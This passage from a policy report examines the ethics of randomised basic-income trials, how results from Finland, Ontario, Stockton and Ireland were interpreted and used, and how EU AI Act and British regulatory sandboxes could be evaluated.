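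The rule's weak point is its "if" clause. *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* concedes that people reasonably disagree about what justice demands. Supporters of basic income, for example, would say that a just government could easily pay more than C$8,472, so Ontario was giving the control group less than it was owed. The rule identifies the right question, but people will often answer it according to their politics.

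MacKay allows more leeway to agencies that cannot introduce the best policy themselves. The US Department of Agriculture gave 7,500 people on food benefits a bonus of 30 cents for each benefit dollar they spent on fruit and vegetables. MacKay assumes that food benefits were too low, but only Congress could raise them. So the department could fairly test the bonus as long as experts did not expect it to leave people worse off than the existing scheme. Stockton could defend its trial in a similar way, because it does not set state or federal benefits.

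Researchers in Scotland met the same problem when officials asked them whether the country could pilot a basic income. In *What Are the Implications of Applying Equipoise in Planning Citizens Basic Income*, McCartney, Craig and colleagues thought most researchers would expect extra income to improve health, especially among the poor. They were much less sure about its other effects. A basic income might, for example, interact badly with disability benefits and leave some people with less money. They concluded that these doubts made a randomised trial ethical.

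Some economists justify a trial by uncertainty about whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. This is a sensible question for a finance ministry but a poor ethical test. Almost nobody knows whether a given policy is the best possible use of money, so almost every trial would pass.

### When there is not enough for everyone

Mexico could not bring its cash programme PROGRESA to every poor community at once, so some had to wait whether or not anyone was studying them. A lottery can be the fairest way to decide who goes first in such cases. MacKay adds that the shortage must be real, the people in the lottery must have equally strong claims, and nobody with an equal claim may be left out. Mexico would have wronged communities if it had kept them waiting after it could afford to pay them, just to prolong the study.

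McCartney and colleagues point out that a pilot without a lottery also leaves most people with nothing. If equipoise matters in a randomised trial, it should matter in such a pilot too. Choosing the sites by hand produces weaker evidence and lets officials favour particular places. Still, their group could not agree on whether to randomise or accept the uncertainty. Under their preferred design, only one community would have received the money. A lottery would have made the choice of that community fairer, but anything else that happened there during the trial could have looked like an effect of the payments.

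People often have unequal claims to help. In 2010 New York City tested Homebase, a programme that offers households at risk of homelessness services such as legal referrals and help with rent arrears. It helped about 5,500 households a year and turned away about 1,500. Researchers randomly assigned 208 households to receive help and 207 to receive none. The trial did not reduce the number of households the city helped, but critics objected to turning people away by lottery. Under MacKay's later conditions, their objection has force if some of these households were much closer to eviction than others. The city could have addressed it by holding the lottery only among households in similar need.

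Rules like these will sometimes prevent valuable research. MacKay's first response to this complaint is "tough", but he accepts that a large enough benefit might occasionally outweigh a minor unfairness.

### Who agreed to take part

The Homebase researchers asked for consent, but households that refused could not get help from the programme while the trial was enrolling, so a family facing eviction had little choice but to agree.

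*Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, by MacKay and Chakrabarti, argues that governments often don't need people's consent to test a policy on them. A parliament can change everyone's benefits without asking each person, so it seems odd that it should need permission to change the benefits of 2,000. Citizens have a vote on welfare policy but no individual veto. A government body may therefore experiment without consent if it has the authority to set the policy being tested and can collect the data without intruding on people's private lives. Researchers who want blood samples or details of household spending still need consent. Because real governments make mistakes and can lose the public's trust, MacKay and Chakrabarti want regulations to require consent unless getting it would cost too much or spoil the results.

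Finland's trial comes close to this model. Kangas notes that it was compulsory, unlike all other basic income experiments. Jauhiainen and colleagues report that nobody told the control group about the trial, although anyone could look up the criteria for inclusion. Only the telephone survey and the later interviews were voluntary, and Kela's ethics committee reviewed both. Researchers invited 988 recipients to an interview and spoke to 81 who had returned a consent form.

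In a report for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, the think tank Tänk warned that a trial would need a special law because it would temporarily treat citizens unequally. After the constitutional law committee accepted this inequality, Parliament in effect consented for the participants. VATT (2017), the state's institute for economic research, observes that few trials interfere as much with constitutional rights and calls the law a valuable precedent.

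The same concern for equality had limited the trial to a single payment level. MacKay thinks a government may treat people differently if doing so serves an important public purpose, no more equal method would work, and the purpose outweighs the interests it harms. By that standard, several payment levels could have been acceptable, and testing them would have shown whether larger payments had larger effects.

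In Stockton, people applied to take part and could turn the money down. The main danger was that $500 a month would count as income and reduce their other benefits. The project obtained waivers for some of these, advised people individually before they accepted, and set aside money to compensate anyone who lost benefits. But a voluntary trial only shows how the money affects people who apply, and most of the invited households did not.

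In Kenya, GiveDirectly explained the payments at village meetings and then enrolled adults individually. Anyone could refuse the money, but they would still be affected by everyone else in the village receiving it. For example, farm wages rose, which helped labourers and hurt the farmers who hired them. A charity has no authority to set welfare policy, so it has to rely on local permission, individual consent and a reasonable expectation that the side effects will be small or mostly good.

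### Should a right have to pass a trial?

Guy Standing, an economist who has campaigned for basic income for decades, objects to making its introduction depend on trials. He sees a basic income as a matter of justice, because it shares wealth that earlier generations created and gives people more freedom and security, and he does not think pilots can show whether it is right. He recalls that defenders of slavery said there was no evidence that emancipation would benefit the economy or the slaves themselves. Abolitionists replied that freedom should come first, and the resources to make it work afterwards. Standing still supports pilots because he thinks they can show how best to introduce a basic income and can answer claims that it makes people lazy.

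His example is sound, and MacKay's rule leads to the same conclusion. The best feasible policy has to respect people's rights, so no result could justify a trial in which one arm kept people enslaved.

Basic income is different because someone who believes that everyone is entitled to a decent minimum may still doubt that equal payments to all are the best way to provide it. If the American model described in the last section is correct, taxing wages to fund a large basic income would leave later generations worse off, including many of the people Standing wants to help. Whether the model is correct is a factual question that trials can only partly answer. Standing's objection is stronger against a government that already has good reason to act but keeps ordering pilots instead.

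### Ontario's cancellation

In April 2017, Ontario announced its trial in Hamilton, Lindsay and Thunder Bay. About 4,000 people on low incomes would receive payments for three years, and the control group brought the total to more than 6,000. All had given informed consent.

During the 2018 election campaign, the Progressive Conservatives said they would let the trial finish. They won and cancelled it that summer, and the last payments went out in March 2019. The new government also disbanded the evaluation team and called in its data, so nobody could analyse the results. Researchers at two universities later surveyed 217 former recipients. Most said their health had been better during the trial, but the survey was small and had no control group, so it cannot replace the lost evaluation.

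Many participants had made plans, such as going to college, that depended on three years of income. A single person with no earnings who was paid for only one year lost about C$17,000, the difference between the trial's payments and the ordinary benefit over the other two years.

Some participants challenged the cancellation in court, but in 2019 judges refused to overturn it, regarding it as a decision about government policy and spending. Participants then sued for damages, arguing that the province had broken a contract. In March 2024 a judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action on behalf of the other recipients.

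Consent protected people when they joined the trial but not when it ended. Finland did not ask its participants for consent, but the law fixed their payments for the full two years, so a new government could not have stopped them without Parliament. Standing recommends a legally binding commitment to complete any pilot as announced. A government could also give the whole budget to an independent trustee before the first payment, or offer participants a contract they can enforce.

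A trial that is harming people should stop, so a commitment to finish whatever happens would go too far. In medicine, researchers must also stop once the evidence convinces experts that one treatment is better. The terms of a trial should therefore specify who can end it and on what evidence, how long payments will continue afterwards, and who will keep the data. Ontario's government ended its trial before there were any results.

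### When other people bear the risk

A cash trial usually gives the treatment group something extra and takes nothing from the control group, but a trial that relaxes an AI rule can leave the treatment group with less protection than before.

Suppose a rule requires a person to check every loan application that an AI system rejects, and a regulator wants to know whether the check is needed. It exempts some banks, chosen by lottery from volunteers. The banks have agreed to the trial and save money, while their customers risk being wrongly refused a loan. If the check is the best proven protection, policy equipoise allows the exemption only when experts honestly disagree about whether it helps customers. MacKay says an agency may not randomly move people onto a cheaper version of their food benefits that it expects to be worse. By the same reasoning, the banks' savings would not justify the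 trial.

The customers' lack of consent may not be decisive. If the regulator has the authority to abolish the check for everyone, MacKay and Chakrabarti's argument suggests that it may also suspend the check for some.

A company releasing a new AI model has no such authority over the public. Its users agree to its terms, but a pensioner whom a user defrauds with the model's help has not agreed to them. The company cannot ask potential victims for permission because it does not know who they are, and it cannot recall the model once others have copied it.

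Equipoise is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Experts might honestly disagree about whether a new model will do more good than harm overall, but agree that it carries a small chance of catastrophe. Their disagreement would still satisfy equipoise. MacKay and Chakrabarti expect a separate assessment of risks and benefits, and for powerful models that assessment matters more than equipoise.

### Consent under the EU AI Act

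The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has consent rules for companies that test high-risk AI systems on real people outside a regulatory sandbox before putting them on the market. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The company must send a plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to respond. If the authority doesn't respond, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test may last six months and can be extended once, for another six.

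Participants must give informed consent before they take part. The company has to explain the test's purpose, length and any likely inconvenience, and how participants can ask for the system's decision to be reversed or ignored. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their personal data deleted. The company must be able to reverse or ignore whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. After a serious incident, it has to reduce the danger immediately or else suspend or end the test.

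Law enforcement is exempt from seeking consent where asking for it might make a test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterwards. Finland's lawmakers reasoned similarly when they allowed a compulsory trial in which nobody would lose money. But Kela could prevent losses by topping up payments, while a police force may not know whether an AI system's mistaken suggestion has harmed someone.

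The European Commission proposal that led to the 2026 changes to the Act left these consent conditions unchanged. The Commission wanted to allow the same kind of testing for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Inside a sandbox, the regulator and the company agree on the safeguards for each test, and the company may also be spared fines.

The rules protect the people who take part, but a test can affect others too. If an employer tests an AI system that ranks job applicants, an applicant who declines to be ranked may still lose the job to someone the system rated highly. The employer can ignore a ranking until it makes an offer, after which the decision is hard to reverse. Requiring consent also brings back the selection problem, because applicants who agree to be ranked may differ from those who decline.

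These consent rules do not cover the release of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. Even in tests that the rules cover, people who do not take part have to rely on the authority's review of the plan, the limits on the test and the company's liability for any damage it causes.

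## What governments did with pilot results

Kela published the first results of the Finnish trial on 8 February 2019. They showed almost no effect on employment in 2017, and the press reported this as both good and bad news on the same day. *New Scientist* ran the headline "money for nothing won't make us work less". Wyatt (2019) reported in *The Independent*, under the headline *Universal basic income trial in Finland fails to help unemployed people*, that the money did not seem to have made recipients look harder for work. The Adam Smith Institute's *Schrödinger's Basic Income* (2019) puts the two headlines side by side and accepts both.

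### One number, two questions

The headlines address different questions. The Finnish government wanted to know whether a stronger financial incentive to work would move unemployed people into jobs, and in the first year it had almost no effect. Many readers abroad wanted to know whether free money makes people idle, so they found the same result reassuring. A commentary from the University of Helsinki objects that the trial was never meant to answer the second question. The objection is sound because the trial left out people who already had jobs.

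Commentators also chose the outcome that suited them. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reviewed the coverage of Finland's trial in *Universal basic income and the Finnish experiment* (2019). It found that those who called the trial a failure stressed employment, while those who called it a success stressed wellbeing and bureaucracy. One advocate noticed that recipients were 0.85 percentage points more likely to have income from self-employment and earned €21 less from it on average, and took this as support for the idea that people prefer to be their own boss. The official report gave no significance test for either difference.

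Kela had warned that it was "not yet possible to draw any firm conclusions". The Associated Press report quoted this warning, but its headline, *Finnish basic income trial creates happiness, but not jobs*, gave two conclusions (Olsen, 2019).

In *The evaluation of the Finnish BI Experiment reveals the problems*, the evaluators Ylikännö and Kangas (2019) used the missing employment effect to criticize Finland's existing conditional policies. They may be right about those policies, but the trial is weak evidence either way because it kept the job-search rules for many recipients.

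### Where Finnish policy went

Finland first removed some benefit conditions. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Activation model to be repealed at the beginning of 2020* (2019) announced the end of the benefit cuts that had confounded the trial's second year. It was published in December 2019, five months before the final results, so those results cannot have prompted the repeal.

Finland's later benefit changes moved away from the basic income model. In 2024 the government abolished the €300 a month that unemployed people could earn before their benefit fell. According to Kela, this raised the benefit lost by someone earning €400 from €50 to €200. In May 2026 a new general benefit of about €800 a month replaced the two flat-rate unemployment benefits, and more than 230,000 people moved onto it. Kela's *General social security benefit for the unemployed introduced on 1 May* explains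 that claimants must register as jobseekers and lose 50 cents of benefit for every euro they earn. All claimants are now means-tested, so their benefit also falls by half of any rent, dividends or similar income above €311 a month. None of these rules applied to the €560 basic income.

The trial was not to blame for this. In November 2018, before any results, a University of Bath blog post called *Correcting the Narrative* argued that nothing had gone wrong, because Sipilä's government had never been likely to introduce a real basic income. The employment result would not have stopped a minister from making the 2024 change either, because the minister could argue that if greatly increasing the reward for working barely raised employment, reducing it somewhat would barely lower employment.

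### Copies and bans in the United States

The guaranteed income movement was already growing when Stockton's first-year report came out. Tubbs had founded Mayors for a Guaranteed Income nine months earlier, in June 2020. The report gave campaigners a simple figure to quote, the rise in full-time work from 28% to 40%, although the trial was too small to show that the money had caused it. Money for new pilots was also becoming easier to find. De Wispelaere and colleagues list pandemic stimulus programmes, state grants and charities among the sources. The Missoula Current, a Montana news site, credits Stockton with setting off the expansion, but federal stimulus money probably mattered at least as much as the findings.

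*Right on Time* (Economic Security Project, 2026) counts more than 250 pilots in 40 states and the District of Columbia by August 2026. AEI's count, which ends in 2025, is 122. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, now wants policymakers to concentrate on moments of transition, such as the birth of a child, release from prison or leaving foster care. It argues that cash has its largest effects at these times and that the public already accepts that people deserve help then.

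The political argument is plausible, but the evidence needs careful interpretation. A search through 250 mostly small pilots for the populations with the largest effects will find some effects that are large by chance. In one of the group's examples, homelessness among young people leaving foster care in New York fell from 13% to 1% within a year, but some of them would presumably have found housing anyway.

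Opponents responded by trying to ban the pilots. Arkansas passed the first ban in 2023, and Capital & Main, a Californian news outlet, reports that South Dakota, Idaho and Iowa followed. The outlet traces the campaign to the Foundation for Government Accountability, a Florida think tank that argues such payments discourage work and foster dependency. Michigan Public's *After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty* (May 2024) counted ten states where legislators had introduced such bills within a year. CBPP, a Washington think tank that opposes the bans, describes them as part of a wider effort by states to overrule local governments.

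Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, planned to use federal pandemic funds to pay poor households for 18 months. In response to a lawsuit, the state's Supreme Court blocked the payments in April 2024 and kept them on hold in June, as Click2Houston's *Texas Supreme Court keeps Uplift Harris on hold* (2024) reports.

Neither the bans' supporters nor the pilots' supporters waited for reliable evidence. All four bans came before OpenResearch published its trial's employment results in July 2024. The modest fall in work found in that trial is the best evidence the bans' supporters have, and it came from the kind of study they were trying to prevent.

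### Ireland's artists

De Wispelaere and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no trial had led directly to a permanent basic income. The places that had introduced something similar, such as Alaska, Iran and the Brazilian city of Maricá, did so without running a pilot first. Ireland has since come closest to an exception, though only for a very small group.

In 2020 the Green Party, a junior partner in Ireland's coalition, got a basic income trial into the government's programme. This led to the Basic Income for the Arts, which the culture ministry started, funded and ran. From 2022 the scheme paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week for three years. The ministry chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and used about 1,000 of the others as a control group.

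The consultancy Alma Economics published a cost-benefit analysis for the government in September 2025. It put the benefits at just over €100 million and the net cost, after extra taxes and savings on other benefits, at about €72 million, which gives the widely quoted return of €1.39 for every euro spent. But almost €80 million of the benefits was a money value placed on recipients' improved wellbeing. Without it, the benefits were about €20 million, well below the net cost. Economists often value wellbeing this way, and it may be right to judge such a scheme on that basis. But a finance minister who hears the €1.39 figure may wrongly think the state gets its money back.

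The ministry extended the payments for six months while the government considered what to do next. In its October 2025 budget the government promised a permanent successor, and in February 2026 it set the terms at 2,000 places paying €325 a week, in three-year cycles. By then the Greens, who had sponsored the scheme, had lost nearly all their seats and left office. Mexico's PROGRESA also continued after its sponsors left office.

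The narrow target group made the pilot easier to continue. Paying 2,000 people €325 a week costs about €34 million a year, which one ministry can afford without a new tax. The government had funded the pilot, so nobody had to find a new funder when it ended. The ministry that ran the pilot also had the authority to continue it and a working payment system.

However, Finland also had a fairly narrow target group, government money and a responsible agency. The clearest difference is that Ireland tested almost exactly the scheme it later adopted, while Finland paid 2,000 people to test a national reform that would have needed a 43% tax. Two countries are too few to prove that this explains the different outcomes, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence on scaling. Ireland avoided most of the problems of scale because its permanent scheme has the same number of places as the pilot.

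De Wispelaere and colleagues class the Irish trial among those that politicians "downgraded or reduced in scope". The trial led to a lasting policy for artists but produced very little information about what a basic income would do for anyone else.

### Why caveats fail

Most of the misreadings in Finland and the United States concerned limits that the researchers had stated. Widerquist argues in *Problems with Pilot Projects* that clearer or longer caveats would not have helped. Citizens and politicians want to know whether a permanent, national basic income would work and whether to introduce one, but a trial compares two groups of people for a short time. Specialists know how far such a comparison is from answering those questions, so a short list of caveats is enough for them.

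Other readers usually get caveats about how the lottery worked and how many people took part, but seldom about how little the result implies about the national policy. Readers who miss that point will take the result as the researchers' best estimate of whether basic income works, and treat the trial as a test that the policy passes or fails. In December 2016, for example, *MIT Technology Review* promised in a headline that in 2017 "we will find out if a basic income makes sense".

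Widerquist recommends that researchers find out what the public wants to know, design the trial around the parts it can address, and relate every finding to what he calls the bottom line, an overall judgement of the policy as a long-term national scheme. That last step takes a second round of analysis, using simulations, other studies and plain reasoning about wages and taxes. He also recommends that researchers state openly where people disagree about values. For instance, a fall in working hours is bad news only to someone who thinks that poor people should work at least as much as they do now.

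Applied to Finland in February 2019, this might have produced an opening like the following:

> We still do not know whether Finland should introduce a basic income. Letting unemployed people keep much more of their wages made little difference to how much they worked in the first year. A national scheme would need higher taxes, which would take back most of that gain for many of them. We did not study people who already have jobs.

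A journalist could still write a misleading headline above this, but it would take more effort.

The remedy has drawbacks, some of which Widerquist admits. The second round of analysis depends on assumptions, so it may add a disputed forecast to a fair comparison. He also wants researchers to give less weight to work effort because he considers wellbeing more important. That value judgement is contested, and a government that has to fund the scheme from taxes on wages has good reason to care about how many hours people work. He does not show that readers would better understand the kind of report he proposes. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving randomly chosen readers different versions and asking them what the trial had found.

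### Studying the politics

The Finnish parties' views on benefits were largely settled, so even a perfectly understood result might have changed little. De Wispelaere and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the politics of trials as closely as their outcomes. They argue that the coalition that agrees to a trial also shapes who gets the money, how much and for how long, and that these choices affect what the trial can later achieve.

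One proposal is to group trials by the level of government that starts, funds and runs them. A national trial depends on party competition and coalition deals. A regional one may need help from an unwilling national government, which is how Scotland's plans failed. City trials are the most varied, and in the United States a hostile state legislature can stop them. The proposal also includes trials that never took place, because studying only completed trials would hide what usually stops them. In March 2023, for example, Catalonia's parliament removed most of the funding for a large planned trial.

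One analysis divides a trial's influence into three kinds: knowledge about the policy, changes to existing programmes, and shifts in public debate or political support. By this measure, Ontario's cancelled trial had a significant political effect because it raised public awareness and support, whereas Finland completed its trial but compromised so much on the design that the trial had little influence. The analysis also credits the US pilots with building support for child tax credits.

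These categories capture effects that a count of adopted policies would miss. They also make it hard for any trial to count as a failure, since almost every trial prompts discussion. Ontario's trial won public support without producing official results, so the planned evaluation was not what persuaded people.

### Agreeing on the decision first

Before a trial starts, its sponsors should publish which results would lead to which decision, and who will make it. The council in the invented town, which would fund the payments only for a gain of at least 5 percentage points in employment, could publish this table:

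| 95% confidence interval for the gain | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All above 5 points | 6 to 10 | Fund the scheme from next year's budget |
| All below 5 points | 1.7 to 4.3 | End the scheme |
| Includes 5 points | −1 to 7 | Extend the trial to other towns, or vote on other grounds and say so |

Writing the table can show the council, before it spends anything, that its trial is probably too small to settle the question. With 2,000 people, the interval extends about 4 points on either side of the estimate, so any estimate between 1 and 9 points falls in the last row.

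The table also settles in advance which question the trial should answer. If the Finnish government had announced that it would take the next step only if employment rose by at least 10%, journalists could still have written about idleness or happiness, but everyone could have checked the result against that test. The first-year interval ran from a 5% fall to an 11% rise, so its upper end was just above the threshold and the result would have belonged in the undecided row. If the sponsors can't think of any result that would change their decision, they don't need the trial to make it, though they may still want one to rehearse delivery or win support.

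Naming the decision-maker is just as useful. Stockton could not introduce a state or national guaranteed income, and its mayor, Michael Tubbs, had lost re-election before the first-year report came out. No official had committed to acting on the findings. In Ireland, by contrast, the ministry that received the evaluation could put a proposal to the cabinet.

Publishing such a plan cannot bind later governments, and a single threshold leaves out other outcomes that people value, such as mental health. Circumstances can also change, as they did in Stockton when the pandemic arrived. The government should therefore be free to depart from its plan if it explains why. This is less strict than a rule that takes effect automatically at a preset signal, but politicians who want a trial mainly to postpone a decision will still dislike it.

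Governments are rarely involved in AI-related trials. The Center for Global Development found a government involved in 10.7% of such trials in the American Economic Association's registry, slightly less than the 14.1% for all trials there. The count is generous because it includes any trial in an explicitly public institution or service, even if no official plans to use the results. The Center argues that governments are unlikely to adopt or scale up projects they had no part in at the start, and wants funders to set up joint research agendas with particular governments. Early government involvement matters more for a rule about AI, which only a legislature or regulator can change, than for an AI tutor, which a school may be able to buy on its own.

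## Regulatory sandboxes as experiments

In a regulatory sandbox the government is involved from the start, because the regulator decides who takes part and supervises the test. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced the first one in 2015. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counts 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. The EU's AI Act now requires every member state to open one for AI or share one with other member states. The legal objectives of these AI sandboxes include "evidence-based regulatory learning", as *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out.

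### From application to exit

Suppose a start-up has built an AI system that helps banks screen loan applications. Under the AI Act, whose current rules on this are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* and the article before it, the start-up would go through seven steps:

1. It applies to the national authority, alone or together with a bank that wants to use the system. Nobody has to take part, and small firms pay nothing unless they cause exceptional costs.
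2. The authority judges the application against criteria that must be transparent and fair, and answers within three months.
3. The authority and the start-up agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods of the test.
4. The start-up tests its system under supervision, for a period that suits the project and that the authority can extend. If the test involves real loan applicants, the plan's two parties must also agree on safeguards for them.
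5. The authority does not fine the start-up for breaking the AI Act during the test, as long as it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.
6. The test ends with an exit report. The start-up can use its records from the sandbox to help show that the system complies with the Act.
7. The authority reports every year to the EU's AI Office on incidents and lessons, and can recommend changes to the Act.

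The protection from fines is limited. Under the 2024 wording, which activeMind.legal reproduces, the start-up remains liable for any damage it causes to other people. It is exempt from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for those laws also supervised the test and gave guidance. Some sandboxes in other fields go further and suspend a rule during the test.

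Article 58 does not require a comparison group, so an authority can complete all seven steps and still not learn how the start-up, or the people applying for loans, would have fared without the sandbox.

### One working sandbox in 27 countries

The AI Act originally required member states to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter VI*). The amendments also allow the AI Office to open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises.

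The extra year was needed because only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox when negotiators agreed on the extension in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* Spain had opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and by that December the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which 16 countries had not yet announced any plans.

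On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced common principles for sandboxes in every field. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) lists the conditions each country should settle in advance, including who can take part, who is liable and how a product reaches the market after the test. The principles also call for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. No country is required to follow these recommendations.

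The most useful part of the Council's document for learning from sandboxes may be the guidance on collecting and analysing results, along with a call for joint guidance on evaluation. The document comes eight months before most AI sandboxes have to open, so authorities could still plan a comparison before they admit the first firm. Evaluation may matter more than the document suggests. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the proposal behind it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If lawmakers do intend to cut rules based on sandbox results, they will need to know how reliable those results are.

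### What the British sandbox did for firms

The FCA's sandbox is the best studied. Between 2016 and 2019, the period researchers have examined, the FCA admitted firms in cohorts of about 25. It gave each firm a case officer and let it test a product on a limited number of customers for six months. It chose firms that offered a genuine innovation, would benefit British consumers and needed the regulator's help.

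This creates a selection problem, because firms that pass the screening would probably have done better than the rest anyway. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) dealt with it by comparing firms that had entered the sandbox with accepted firms that would enter later. They followed 56 firms from the first five cohorts between 2014 and 2019. After entry, a firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The amount raised rose by about 15%, or $700,000 for an average deal.

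They then compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and a few other respects. The result was almost the same, 15.1%. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to file patents.

Advocates quote the 15% figure, but it is hard to interpret. A firm that raises money 50% more often, in rounds of the same size, raises 50% more money. The reported figure is smaller because the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, which let them include the many quarters in which a firm raised nothing. With so many zeros, the percentage depends on whether the researchers count in dollars or in millions of dollars. The change in the chance of raising money is easier to understand.

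Comparing early with late entrants also has a weakness, because it works only if the date of entry is unrelated to a firm's prospects at that moment. The researchers found few differences between cohorts, and no sign that firms were already raising more before they entered. But a start-up may apply to the sandbox when its product is nearly ready, which is also when it would start looking for investors. Its fundraising would then rise around the time of entry even if the sandbox had no effect.

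Hellmann and colleagues studied the same sandbox and came to a different conclusion. In their data, sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for matched firms outside. However, the sandbox firms had raised money slightly more often before entry (19.6%) than after (16.2%). Hellmann and colleagues infer that the FCA picks better firms and find no evidence that the sandbox improves them.

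The two studies conflict less than this suggests. The second has only 38 sandbox firms in its fundraising sample. It estimates that entry lowered the chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points, and the published statistics imply a confidence interval from about −8 to +6. The 3.1-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues found is well inside that interval. The sandbox may help firms raise money, but these studies leave considerable doubt.

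### Investors and customers

Even if the effect is real, it may come from investors trusting the sandbox label. Cornelli and colleagues found the largest gains among small, young firms and a rise in first-time and foreign investors, who would otherwise know little about the firm. The gains appeared soon after entry and later faded. The researchers interpret these findings as a sign that investors treated entry as a stamp of approval. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the case officers' advice was useful too.

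A stamp of approval can help a firm raise money without changing its product. It may also hurt firms that are refused, because investors who know of the refusal may think less of them. But Hellmann and colleagues found that in the year after firms entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared and raised money in the same industry. They suggest that outsiders copy solutions the regulator has accepted, though only some of the time lags they tested gave significant results. If outsiders did benefit, a comparison with firms in the same industry understates the sandbox's effect, just as a study in Kenya would have understated the effect of cash if it had used recipients' neighbours as its control group.

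These findings don't show what happened to customers. A lender whose software steers people into expensive loans may look more profitable to investors than an honest competitor. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability, and Hellmann and colleagues looked only at firms and industries.

The FCA's own figures also lack a comparison group. FCA (2026) reports preliminary research suggesting that about 71% of past participants were still active in September 2026, but nobody can tell how many would have survived without the sandbox. A surviving firm may also have dropped the product it tested.

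### Seven medical products

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a British sandbox for AI that counts as a medical device. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the agency chose seven products from 51 applications so that each of three regulatory problems would appear in several products: how to keep an AI system within its stated purpose, how to handle updates and monitoring after sale, and how to measure the performance of AI that reads laboratory samples.

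Agency staff and the developers wrote the test plans together. Four of the seven products went through only a workshop, where experts discussed simulated situations. The other three also went through technical tests, which the developers ran and analysed themselves, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. "Real-world testing" here meant testing that used past or synthetic data and did not affect anyone's care.

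The most instructive case was Tortus, which listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. Its developer tested two safety mechanisms. One removes statements the AI has made up, and it worked both in the laboratory and on real notes. The other stops people from manipulating the system into doing things outside its purpose. It worked well in the laboratory but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors were not trying to manipulate the system.

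Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes still contained material outside the product's purpose, such as content that could influence a diagnosis. With guardrails on, 20% did. Given the result for the second mechanism, other controls probably account for most of the drop.

Tortus also scored 0.989 for precision, so roughly one in 90 of the items it produced was wrong. Workshop participants worried that doctors would check the notes less carefully as they came to trust them. The report therefore recommends that manufacturers monitor human oversight over time, for example by recording how long users spend on each review. Another product, a weight-loss assistant from Numan, showed that several harmless features can together make a product that people regard as a medical device.

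The agency reached these useful findings through case studies. The comparison of notes with and without guardrails covers a single product. Nobody compared products inside the Airlock with similar ones outside, so the programme cannot show whether taking part made a product safer or got it to patients sooner. The independent evaluation used interviews, surveys and observation, and found that participants were very satisfied but wanted the discussions to lead to clearer guidance.

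That has yet to happen. The report makes 31 recommendations, many of them for new guidance, but the agency states on the report's web page that the report is not formal guidance. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, and the agency has promised to focus on turning findings into policy.

### Five questions for a sandbox

The five questions from the start of this report give quite different answers for the three schemes:

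| | FCA sandbox | AI Airlock | AI Act sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the thing tested the policy in question? | Mostly new products, with a case officer's help | Seven products, and how current guidance applies to them | AI systems under the existing Act, with protection from fines |
| Could the trial detect the effect? | Perhaps an effect on fundraising, after several cohorts | No comparison between firms | Unlikely in one country; Spain began with 12 systems |
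| Who else is affected? | Rejected applicants and other firms in the industry | Hardly anyone during the tests | Competitors, and people the system assesses |
| Would the effect survive scaling? | The label loses value if every firm has it | Specialist support would be costly to repeat | Depends on staffing, which will vary by country |
| Who bears the risk? | A limited number of customers | Hardly anyone during the tests | People in real-world tests, who can claim damages |

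The top row matters most for lawmakers, who usually want to know what a rule does, for example whether a compulsory human check prevents banks from wrongly refusing loans. Studies of the FCA's sandbox estimate how a place in it affects a firm, and the Airlock's tests show how a product behaves. A regulator can learn about a rule's practical difficulties by watching 12 firms comply with it, but to measure the rule's effect, the regulator has to apply it in some cases and not in others.

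### A sandbox with a lottery

A regulator could measure a sandbox's effect by choosing participants through a lottery. It would first reject ineligible or unsafe applicants, then draw from the rest. Some sandboxes would probably attract enough applicants for this. The Airlock had 36 applications for four places in its pilot and 51 for seven in its second phase, according to Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), although not all applicants would have been eligible.

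Under the AI Act, sandboxes should keep up with demand, so an authority could find it difficult to turn away qualified firms permanently. It could instead use the lottery to decide which firms enter first and which wait a year. The comparison between the two groups would then last only that year.

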